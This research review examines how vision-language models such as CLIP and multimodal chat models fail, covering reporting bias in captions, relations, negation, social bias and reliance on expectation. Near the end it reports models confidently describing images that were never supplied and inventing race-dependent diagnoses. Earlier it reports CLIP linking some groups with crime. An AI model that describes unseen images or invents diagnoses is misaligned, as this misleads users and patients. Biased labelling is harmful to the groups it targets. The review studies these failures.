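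Kim and colleagues built a test from images that show only a shape or only a texture, using classes that people easily recognise from that cue. All three OpenCLIP encoders tested showed a clear shape preference, whereas with the cue-conflict images the result was significant for only one. DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, also showed a shape preference on the new test.

Fine detail in an image strongly affects both shape bias and error consistency. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images before showing them to an OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and its shape bias rose steadily from 60% as the blur increased. The image generator Imagen, used as a classifier, had reached an error consistency of 0.31 and a shape bias of 99%. Other researchers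 had linked these scores to its training as a generator, but Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and the same resizing raised OpenCLIP's error consistency to 0.35. Blurring doesn't teach a model anything about objects, so part of the difference between CLIP and people comes from fine detail that people may not pick up in 200 milliseconds.

### Newer comparisons of errors

How human-like a model's errors appear also depends on the task and on how long people see the image. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images designed for models trained on web data, reported error consistency between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about images, and the best reached about 0.4. Individual participants' agreement with the other participants was 0.51 to 0.63, but only 0.37 to 0.39 when they saw the image briefly.

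On at least one task, the strongest chat models have exceeded the average level of agreement between people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how observers group visual elements. Agreement averaged 0.489 for pairs of people and 0.54 to 0.59 for the strongest models. SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its errors followed theirs less closely than those of the chat model Claude Opus 4.6 did. The correlation between a model's success on an item and the share of people who got it right was 0.53 for SigLIP and 0.81 for Claude.

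### Does a preference for shape mean fewer shortcuts?

A high shape bias doesn't protect CLIP from typographic attacks. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input has nearly three times the shape bias of its ResNet-50. But it named the right object in 33.9% of SCAM's photographs with handwritten words, compared with 36.6% for the ResNet-50. Among the LLaVA 1.6 chat models, the 34B version had the lowest shape bias, at 56.0%, and by far the best score on SCAM.

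This is less surprising given that letters are shapes. A model that attends to outlines could use them to read "taxi" on a note, and the cue-conflict test doesn't penalise it for relying on the word. The test measures only whether a model favours shape or texture, but a shortcut can use any feature that correlates with the label.

Tu and colleagues compared models on ImageNet photographs labelled by what makes each one unusual. CLIP models did better than other models of similar overall accuracy on photographs with unusual shapes or textures, about the same on unusual backgrounds, and worse on unusual poses.

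Similar errors can be a sign of shared shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different architectures trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68 on edge drawings. The figure was only 0.10 for two ResNet-50s when one was trained on ImageNet and the other on a repainted version of it. The researchers suggest that models trained on the same data make similar errors because they rely on the same shortcuts.

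## What do web captions leave out, and which associations do they pass on?

A caption records what its writer thought worth mentioning. Few people write that a banana is yellow, that a mug is to the left of a plate or that a street has no cars on it. People also write about murders and plane crashes far out of proportion to how often they happen. A model trained on captions can therefore miss things that are plain in the picture. It can also learn to associate groups of people with subjects such as terrorism, even when nothing in the picture suggests them.

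### Reporting bias in text and image labels

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things occur and how often people mention them. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. Phrases like "her eyes" outnumbered phrases like "her spleen" by 390 to 1. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often.

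Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people leave things unsaid. Speakers omit what their listeners already know, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that people in conversation should be as informative as necessary, but no more. They also prefer to talk about things that interest people. They therefore call a yellow pencil just "a pencil" but mention the color of a blue one.

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) found the same pattern in image descriptions. The team used COCO, a dataset in which each photograph has several captions and a separate list of the objects it shows. The kind of object that captions left out most was mentioned only about half as often as it appeared. In one example, people called a Vespa scooter yellow but did not mention the colour of a bunch of bananas.

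A classifier trained on such descriptions learns what people mention, which may differ from what is there. Misra and colleagues separated the two by writing the probability of a mention as

$$P(\text{mentioned}) = r_1 v + r_0(1-v)$$

where $v$ is the probability that the feature is visible, $r_1$ the probability that people mention it if it is, and $r_0$ the probability that they mention it if it isn't. Suppose that people call bananas yellow in 4% of captions. An ordinary classifier would learn to give "yellow" a probability of 0.04 on a picture of bananas. The split model can fit the same captions with $v = 1$ and $r_1 = 0.04$, so it can recognise the colour and still predict that nobody will mention it. CLIP's loss makes no such separation.

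### What contrastive training does with an omission

A little probability theory shows what CLIP's loss rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *t* is the right caption in the batch for an image *x* is proportional to $p(t \mid x)/p(t)$, where $p(t \mid x)$ is how likely people are to write *t* for this image and $p(t)$ is how common *t* is overall. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these, so an ideal model would have

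$$\frac{s(x,t)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} + \text{constant}$$

where $s(x,t)$ is the cosine similarity and τ the temperature. Real encoders only approximate this, but the formula explains several of their failures. If people write the same captions for dogs facing left and dogs facing right, the ideal model gives both photographs the same score with every caption. And since nobody writes "the grass is eating the horse", training never tests that sentence, and the model may score it as highly as "the horse is eating the grass".

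Leaving colours out of captions does less damage than leaving out relations. A model can learn "yellow" from scooters and apply it to bananas, because the colour looks much the same on both. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that relations don't transfer so easily. For example, "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

Kamath and colleagues also estimated how often captions state such things. They searched for keywords and checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because a word like "right" also appears in phrases that don't describe position, such as "right of way". LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are chat models with public training data.

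| What the text states | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 training data | Molmo training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 16.8% |
| Absence or negation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Web captions tend to leave out counts, spatial relations and negation, whereas the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION-2B's captions. Kamath and colleagues explain these omissions with Grice's rules of conversation. Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers need the number. "A cat left of a dog" doesn't specify whose left, and "there are no parrots" would be odd to write unless someone expected parrots.

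Even if only 0.1% of two billion captions contain spatial prepositions, that is about two million captions, so rarity may not be the whole problem. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, suggest that prepositions also do little to help the model in training when they do appear. A batch of 32,000 captions may include several breeds of dog, which forces the model to tell breeds apart, but it is unlikely to include two captions that differ only in "on" and "under".

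### Word order and relations

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models are sensitive to how the words of a caption fit together. (A bag of words is a text's words without their order.) The models chose between the true caption and one with two parts exchanged. CLIP chose correctly 63% of the time when the exchanged parts were the objects in a relation, such as the horse and the grass, and 62% when they were attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door". Guessing would score 50%. Another model, BLIP, gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

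The team then tested whether models need word order to match pictures with captions. When it shuffled the words in every caption of two standard retrieval tests, most models found the right pictures nearly as often as before. Contrastive training also has models match pictures with captions, so a model can ignore word order as a shortcut and still do well at the task.

Kamath, Hessel and Chang tested spatial relations with 820 photographs of household objects. Each set of four shows the same two objects in different positions, such as a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. The models had to choose the correct caption for each photograph from the four captions for its set. CLIP's ViT-B/32 was right 31.0% of the time and its ViT-L/14 26.1%. Guessing gives 25%, and people score 100%.

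The image embeddings themselves seem to represent position poorly. The researchers took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted that of a mug under the table and added that of a bowl under the table. If the difference between "on" and "under" were a consistent direction, the result should be closest to a bowl on the table. This worked in only 9% of cases across four CLIP models, below the 25% expected from a random choice among the four positions, probably because the result stayed closest to the bowl under the table, whose embedding had been added. The same arithmetic worked in 61% of cases when the objects differed in colour, and the models always chose the right colour caption.

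How well CLIP models judge some spatial relations depends on the caption's wording. "Background" occurs in 0.84% of LAION-2B's captions, about four times as often as all the prepositions in the study combined. Two CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 52% (chance is 50%) when deciding which of two objects was "behind" the other, but 67% when the captions used "in the background". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to the comparison between images and sentences, not to either embedding alone.

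### Tests that a model can pass without the picture

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that many of these tests use wrong captions that a reader can reject without looking at the picture, such as "the grass is eating the horse". Two text-only models, one that rates a sentence's plausibility and one that checks its grammar, beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks.

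CLIP's low scores still count against it despite this flaw, because it failed even though the wording revealed the answer. But the flaw casts doubt on methods that raise the scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with "hard negatives", which are wrong captions made by swapping words in the right ones, and had added similar photographs to each batch. Their model, NegCLIP, raised accuracy on relations from 63% to 81%, but it could have done so by learning to reject odd sentences.

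Hsieh and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, then checked them by hand and removed any that still described the picture correctly. They then selected examples so that neither text-only model could do better than chance. The table compares CLIP's ViT-B/32 with fine-tuned versions:

| Model | Exchanged words, older method | Exchanged words, SugarCrepe | Replaced words, SugarCrepe |
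|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.6% | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Fine-tuned without hard negatives | 68.8% | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| NegCLIP | 94.4% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 98.7% |

Fine-tuning with hard negatives raised scores on the older kind of test by nearly 26 points more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the advantage was only 4.5 points on SugarCrepe's exchanged words and less than one point on its replaced words. CLIP models recognise which objects a caption names. The best of the 17 models chose the right caption 96.9% of the time when the wrong one named a different object, but none exceeded 67.5% when both captions named the same objects in exchanged roles.

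Hard negatives can also fail during training. Kamath, Hessel and Chang fine-tuned CLIP on four million LAION captions containing prepositions, each paired with a copy that had the opposite preposition. Accuracy on their photographs fell slightly, from 31.0% to 29.3%, and the training loss stayed at about 5.0. They concluded that the model had narrowed the choice to the two versions but couldn't pick the correct one. But guessing evenly between two captions would give a loss of only about 0.7, so their explanation can't account for all of the loss.

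### Negation

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the correct caption for each picture from four options, some of which stated that an object was absent. OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 39% of the time on COCO pictures, and most of the other CLIP models were close to the 25% expected from guessing. On another set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption stated only what was present, and 3% of the time when it stated only what was absent.

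A score of 3% is too low to come from guessing, but it is what we would expect if the model ignored the word "not". Such a model would match a picture of a cat to "This image does not include a cat" over "This image does not include a dog", because the picture contains a cat. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the text encoder's embeddings of affirmative and negative captions overlapped, which supports this explanation.

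The shared space does allow for negation in principle. Suppose that beaches and people correspond to two perpendicular directions, *b* and *p*, each of length 1. An ideal encoder could place "a beach with no people" along *b* − *p*, whereas one that ignores "no" would place it along *b* + *p*:

| Sentence embedding | Cosine, empty beach (*b*) | Cosine, crowded beach (*b* + *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| *b* − *p* | 0.71 | 0 |
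| *b* + *p* | 0.71 | 1 |

The second encoder ranks the crowded beach first, the opposite of what the user asked for.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Alhamoud and colleagues blame the lack of negation in training captions, while *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the way models define and compare image-text pairs also contributes. Fine-tuning provides some evidence. Alhamoud and colleagues took about 10 million web images, used a language model to suggest plausible objects for each, and checked with a detector that those objects were absent. The language model then wrote new captions that mentioned their absence. The researchers also built a set in which each image had one correct caption and three wrong ones, and trained CLIP to choose between them.

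| Fine-tuning data for CLIP | Search with ordinary captions | Search with negation | Choosing a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negation | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negation and multiple-choice training | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

The search columns show how often the right picture was among the first five results. Captions with negation raised this score by almost 10 points, but the original captions alone accounted for 6.5 points. The new text contributed more to the gain in choosing captions, since the original captions lowered that score. But the language model that produced the new text also reworded the test captions, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with its style. Nearly half the answers were wrong even in the best result.

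Chat models also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions, and their accuracy dropped substantially when the questions contained a negation. As model size increased, accuracy first fell and then rose.

### Image pairs that CLIP cannot tell apart

CLIP may give nearly the same embedding to pictures that differ in a detail captions rarely mention. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched for such pairs by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. They selected pairs of photographs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2. For each pair, they wrote a question about the difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

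The final test has 150 pairs of pictures and 300 questions. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Chat models got credit for a pair only if they answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would score 25%. LLaVA-1.5 and the other open models scored below 25%, and only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, number and viewpoint, and tested ten image-text encoders on 15 pairs of each type. Larger models and more training data clearly improved scores on only two types, colour and the state an object is in. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matched 19.3% of all pairs correctly, and the best encoder matched 39.3%. With only 15 pairs per type, one pair changes a score by almost 7 points, so model rankings on any single type are unreliable. The pairs were also chosen because one CLIP model confuses them, so the results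 don't measure how common such confusions are in ordinary use.

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both use CLIP encoders, and their performance across the nine types of question correlated with CLIP's at more than 0.7. This suggests that the encoder is partly responsible for their errors, though chat models may also do poorly on some types for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

### Whether more data or better captions help

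Collecting more captions doesn't change how people write them. To see how this affects performance, Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion LAION pairs. Accuracy on position and on before-or-after questions did not improve with scale. Accuracy on negation improved very slightly, with an error rate still near 87%. Counting improved, but at that rate, models would need several orders of magnitude more computation to reach human accuracy. That estimate is an extrapolation, and these trends could change at larger scales.

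| Model | Position | Negation | Counting | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7% | 28.4% | 48.9% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 41.3% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 97.0% |

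The encoders may look better at counting than they are, because the test images came from LAION, on which they trained. The chat models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show what current assistants can do, but some models had largely overcome the problem with position by then. Molmo's developers had asked annotators to mention the number and position of objects, and had added data with the objects' coordinates.

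Adding captions translated into English from other languages did not help either, as a ViT-B/32 trained with them did worse than the ordinary one on everything except negation. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit these things, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

The instructions given to annotators clearly affected what their captions included. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% described what came before or after the scene. These figures rose to 52% and 44% when the instructions asked for both kinds of information, along with counts and positions. Asking only for counts and positions did little to increase the other two, and requiring longer captions mostly produced more of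 what people already mentioned.

The benefit for models is less certain. The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples. Language models learned from human text and have similar tendencies, so using them to write captions isn't a simple solution. Kamath and colleagues found that some of the descriptions GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA-1.5 stated the wrong count or confused left with right.

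### Associations that captions supply in excess

The formula for the ideal model also applies to things that captions mention too often. If captions about a subject accompany pictures of one group more often than pictures in general, $p(t \mid x)/p(t)$ is above 1 and training raises the cosine between those captions and pictures of that group. A photograph can therefore score higher with "criminal" even if it shows nothing criminal.

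Goh and colleagues found such associations in single neurons of CLIP. One neuron responds to both Islam and terrorism, and another links immigration with Latin America. Each neuron outputs a single value that doesn't show which concept activated it, as with the finance neuron that also fires for piggy banks. A picture of a mosque could therefore count as evidence for a label about terrorism.

OpenAI's own audit of CLIP tested how such associations affect the model's labeling of face photographs, using a list of labels that included crime-related and non-human terms. CLIP assigned labels such as "thief" and "criminal" to 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of the images of women. It assigned non-human labels to about 14% of the images of Black people and under 8% of the images of every other racial group. These rates depend on the list of labels, and adding "child" changed them, but the differences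 between groups come from the model.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for the source in the training data. They detected people in the whole dataset and had a classifier label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million of them. Then they took the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these with its usual share:

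| Perceived group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Crime-related captions are about three times as common for people perceived as Middle Eastern as for people overall (an increase of 206%). In the ideal model, this would triple the odds of a crime-related caption, which requires a rise of only 0.011 in cosine similarity at a logit scale of 100. The race labels are uncertain, since two human annotators agreed only slightly more with each other (a kappa of 0.654) than with the classifier (0.638).

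To test whether models pick up such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues compared the data with CLIP models trained on it. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women among the pictures with that word in the caption. They measured the model's association with the category *c* as

$$d(c) = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{women}} - \bar{s}_{\text{men}}}{\sigma}$$

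where the two $\bar{s}$ are the category's average cosine similarities with images of women and of men, and σ is the standard deviation of the similarities over all these images. The dataset's figures accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in $d(c)$, depending on which images they used. So the model's gender associations largely follow how often words and people appear together. Some of the agreement may have another source, because the classifier that labelled the data was itself a caption-trained SigLIP model and sometimes inferred gender from clothing when it could barely see the person. The results for race were inconclusive, as too few captions combined the categories with people who weren't white.

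### Dataset size, filtering and later training

Larger datasets don't weaken these associations. Girrbach and colleagues cite two audits that found more bias in models trained on LAION's 2 billion image-text pairs than in those trained on its 400 million. Birhane and colleagues (2024) found that the larger dataset made models more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals. Al Sahili and colleagues (2025) suggest that a dataset's contents matter more than its size.

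A study of 131 CLIP models, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), supports the view that the choice of data is important. It also found that models that perform better tend to be more biased, so a filter that developers choose because it raises accuracy could raise bias too. Filters that use CLIP's scores might do so directly, by favouring image-caption pairs that fit CLIP's existing associations, much as they favour captions that repeat words printed in the image.

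Bias in an encoder doesn't always reach the systems built on it. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites one study in which bias from pre-training had no effect on later tasks, and another in which it mattered only if the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased. Zero-shot classification has no fine-tuning stage to correct such bias, and earlier work cited in the same paper found that CLIP's biases affect zero-shot results.

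## Do multimodal chat models answer from the image or from expectation?

A chat model can often supply what web captions leave out, such as the colour of a banana, because its language model was trained on much other text. But it can also answer from that knowledge instead of from the image. Current chat models do use their images, but when a clear image contradicts what is usually true, they often give the usual answer anyway. Many also describe images when none were provided.

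Researchers test whether an answer depends on the image by removing the image, replacing it or changing one fact in it. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the image didn't determine it. A correct answer without the image is weaker evidence that the model relies on expectation, because a model that can guess the answer may still use the image when it has one.

### Early datasets for visual question answering

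The problem is older than chat models. VQA, a large dataset from 2015, pairs photographs with questions people wrote while looking at them, and people tend to ask about things that are there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many".

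VQA v2, a new version of the VQA dataset, pairs the original photograph with a similar one that changes the answer to the question. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at most one right. One of the best models of the time, trained on the original data, was about 6 points less accurate on VQA v2 than on the original version.

Some answers were still much more common than others. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2018) therefore rearranged the data into VQA-CP ("changing priors"), in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. The Stacked Attention Network scored about 52% on VQA v2 but only 25% on the rearranged version. This test deliberately penalizes a model that has learned the training frequencies, but a model could gain accuracy just by avoiding the answers that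 were common in training.

### Benchmarks without their pictures

In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in tests of chat models. Without the images, Gemini Pro correctly answered 42.9% of the college-level questions in the MMMU benchmark. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6%, also without the images. That was well above the score of the language model it was built on, which suggests that its multimodal training data had included some of the questions. The team then built MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions chosen to require the image.

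Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy. That ratio includes lucky guesses. On a benchmark of yes-no questions, a model with 80% accuracy would keep five-eighths of it by tossing a coin. The accuracies themselves are more informative, and the number of correct answers that the team reports for three of the benchmarks gives these:

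| Model | MMMU-Pro, without and with images | MedXpertQA-MM, without and with | MicroVQA, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9%, 76.0% | 43.9%, 65.5% | 43.8%, 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6%, 68.0% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 44.9%, 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6%, 81.0% | 37.9%, 77.8% | 32.1%, 68.8% |

Random guessing would score 20–25%. MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet all three models got nearly half of its questions right without images. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding images. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on the two medical and biological benchmarks, where images added 40 and 37 points. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three with images and the least accurate without them, so better guessing can't explain its lead.

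A model can also learn patterns in a benchmark's questions and answers, as with "tennis" in VQA. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only, 3-billion-parameter model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared, and radiologists by more than 10 points on average.

To correct for this, the team deleted every question that any of the compared models could answer without the image. This left about a quarter of each benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the score can't be measuring only how well the model sees. The deletion removes questions that a model got right from expectation alone, so in most of the remaining questions its expectation is wrong.

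### Describing pictures that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues also asked 200 open-ended questions about images that they never attached, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average, which the researchers call a "mirage". When they added instructions that are common in benchmark testing, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro described missing medical images, it reported disease more often than health, and melanoma and heart attacks were among its common diagnoses.

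A second study found a much lower rate. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes about 11,700 responses that Siddharth Vohra collected from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini after leaving out a medical image. The models declined to answer 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis 18% of the time. The invented diagnoses varied with the patient's age, sex and race. In the chest X-ray questions, for example, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for roughly 77% of young Black patients.

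The two studies used different questions and prompts, and a model's mirage rate can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B blank or wrong images, and it answered as if they were the right ones 45% of the time. When the prompt told the model to answer directly, the rate rose to 90%. Across ten open models without that instruction, the rate ranged from 45% to 88%.

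### Familiar objects with one fact changed

Changing one familiar detail in a picture puts it in conflict with expectation. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made pictures of three-legged birds, five-legged mammals, Adidas logos with four stripes, and flags and game boards with an element added or removed. They tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, all of which named and counted everything correctly in the unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and only 2.12% for animals with an extra leg. About 76% of all answers matched what is normally true of the subject.

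The 17.05% average includes optical illusions, for which the models scored about 51% on yes-no questions. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%. But some of the tasks are hard for people too. Their accuracy under time pressure ranged from about 45% to 96%.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used easier counts and tested newer models. It has 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal picture and an altered one, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Choosing from four options, people gave the right count for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen chat models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%).

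Poor counting doesn't explain most of these errors. In 77% of them, the model gave the usual count. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match the usual count about a third of the time. Models also missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with something removed and 22–36% of those with something added.

The answer options don't explain why these scores are higher than those that Vo and colleagues found, since the models still averaged 46.8% on altered pictures when they had to answer without options. But the higher scores don't prove that models have improved, because many of the changes were more conspicuous than one extra leg. The subject matters as well. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports how often models answered correctly, and how often they gave the expected but wrong answer, on altered pictures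 in five areas:

| Area | GPT-5, correct and expected | Claude Sonnet 4, correct and expected | Qwen3-VL 32B, correct and expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is present | 57.7%, 36.5% | 62.3%, 36.2% | 74.4%, 23.1% |
| Counting | 15.1%, 84.5% | 19.5%, 73.7% | 13.0%, 85.8% |
| Fashion | 44.3%, 54.5% | 42.6%, 56.0% | 27.3%, 72.6% |
| Industry | 85.1%, 14.5% | 67.3%, 32.3% | 53.6%, 46.1% |
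| Medicine | 31.5%, 66.3% | 41.5%, 56.8% | 33.1%, 66.4% |

### When expectation is the better guide

Expectation is useful when the picture is unclear. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{five legs}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{four legs}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{five legs})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{four legs})}\times\frac{P(\text{five legs})}{P(\text{four legs})}$$

Suppose one dog picture in 100,000 shows five legs. If a blurred shape is 100 times as likely to appear when the dog has a fifth leg, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 in favour of four. If the picture is sharp, and what it shows is a million times as likely to appear when the dog has a fifth leg, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of five. The altered pictures in *CounterCount* are like the sharp picture, since people almost always count them correctly after a few seconds, so a model that gives the usual answer for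 them is wrong.

The usual answer can also be a reasonable response to the question. Someone who asks how many legs a dog has when a sofa hides two of them probably wants to hear "four". But this ambiguity explains little of the result in *CounterCount*. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw, accuracy on altered images rose by only 4.3 points. If the image is missing, a model can use general knowledge to say what is typical, but not to describe a particular patient's X-ray.

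### SpuriVerse and the errors of one model

The altered pictures are artificial, so they can't show how often expectation misleads models in ordinary use. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from errors on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions wrong. It was then used to identify errors likely due to spurious cues, and 194 questions remained after people checked the results. In one example, an umbrella suggests rain although the sun is shining.

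For each question, the team generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate with the cue. With so few pictures, a model that had a 50% chance of being right on each one would show such a gap by luck 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would do so about 35% of the time. Luck can't explain the whole set, because 64% of the questions passed, but some of the 124 remaining cues may not be real shortcuts.

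The best commercial model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered 37.1% of the paper's 124 original questions correctly. Two open models reached 37.9%, and guessing would give 40.7%. These scores are low partly because the team chose questions that one model had answered wrongly. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on them, tied for last among 15 models, but 47.0% on the generated pictures with the same cues, the third-best result. Choosing questions this way also lowers the scores of other models that make similar errors, and it picks up questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. The scores therefore don't measure how often these models rely on shortcuts in general.

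Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on the generated pictures and tested them on kinds of cue that they had not trained on:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, original questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B, original questions | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
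| Those and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

The researchers suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene. But the tempting answer was wrong in every training example with a cue, so the models could also have learned to distrust tempting answers. That would raise accuracy on SpuriVerse and lower it on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. The 14- to 17-point losses on ordinary questions fit this explanation. A prompt that warned GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original questions and lowered it by only 2 points on ordinary ones.

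### Why the picture loses to the expectation

Training gives a model little reason to look when it can predict the answer from the question. Ahmed and colleagues express this with the loss of the best possible model that uses the image, $L^*$, and that of the best model that ignores it, $L_{\text{text}}$:

$$L_{\text{text}}-L^*=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

Here *A* is the answer, *Q* the question, *V* the image and *H* the remaining uncertainty. The difference, *I*, is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose 95% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow and 5% are green. A model that ignores the images and predicts these frequencies has a loss of about 0.20 on the colour word, compared with 0.69 if half the bananas were green. In a 20-word answer where only the colour depends on the image, this loss averages 0.01 per word.

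Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so training on them never rewards a model for declining to answer. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B only on questions with the right image, the rate at which it accepted blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

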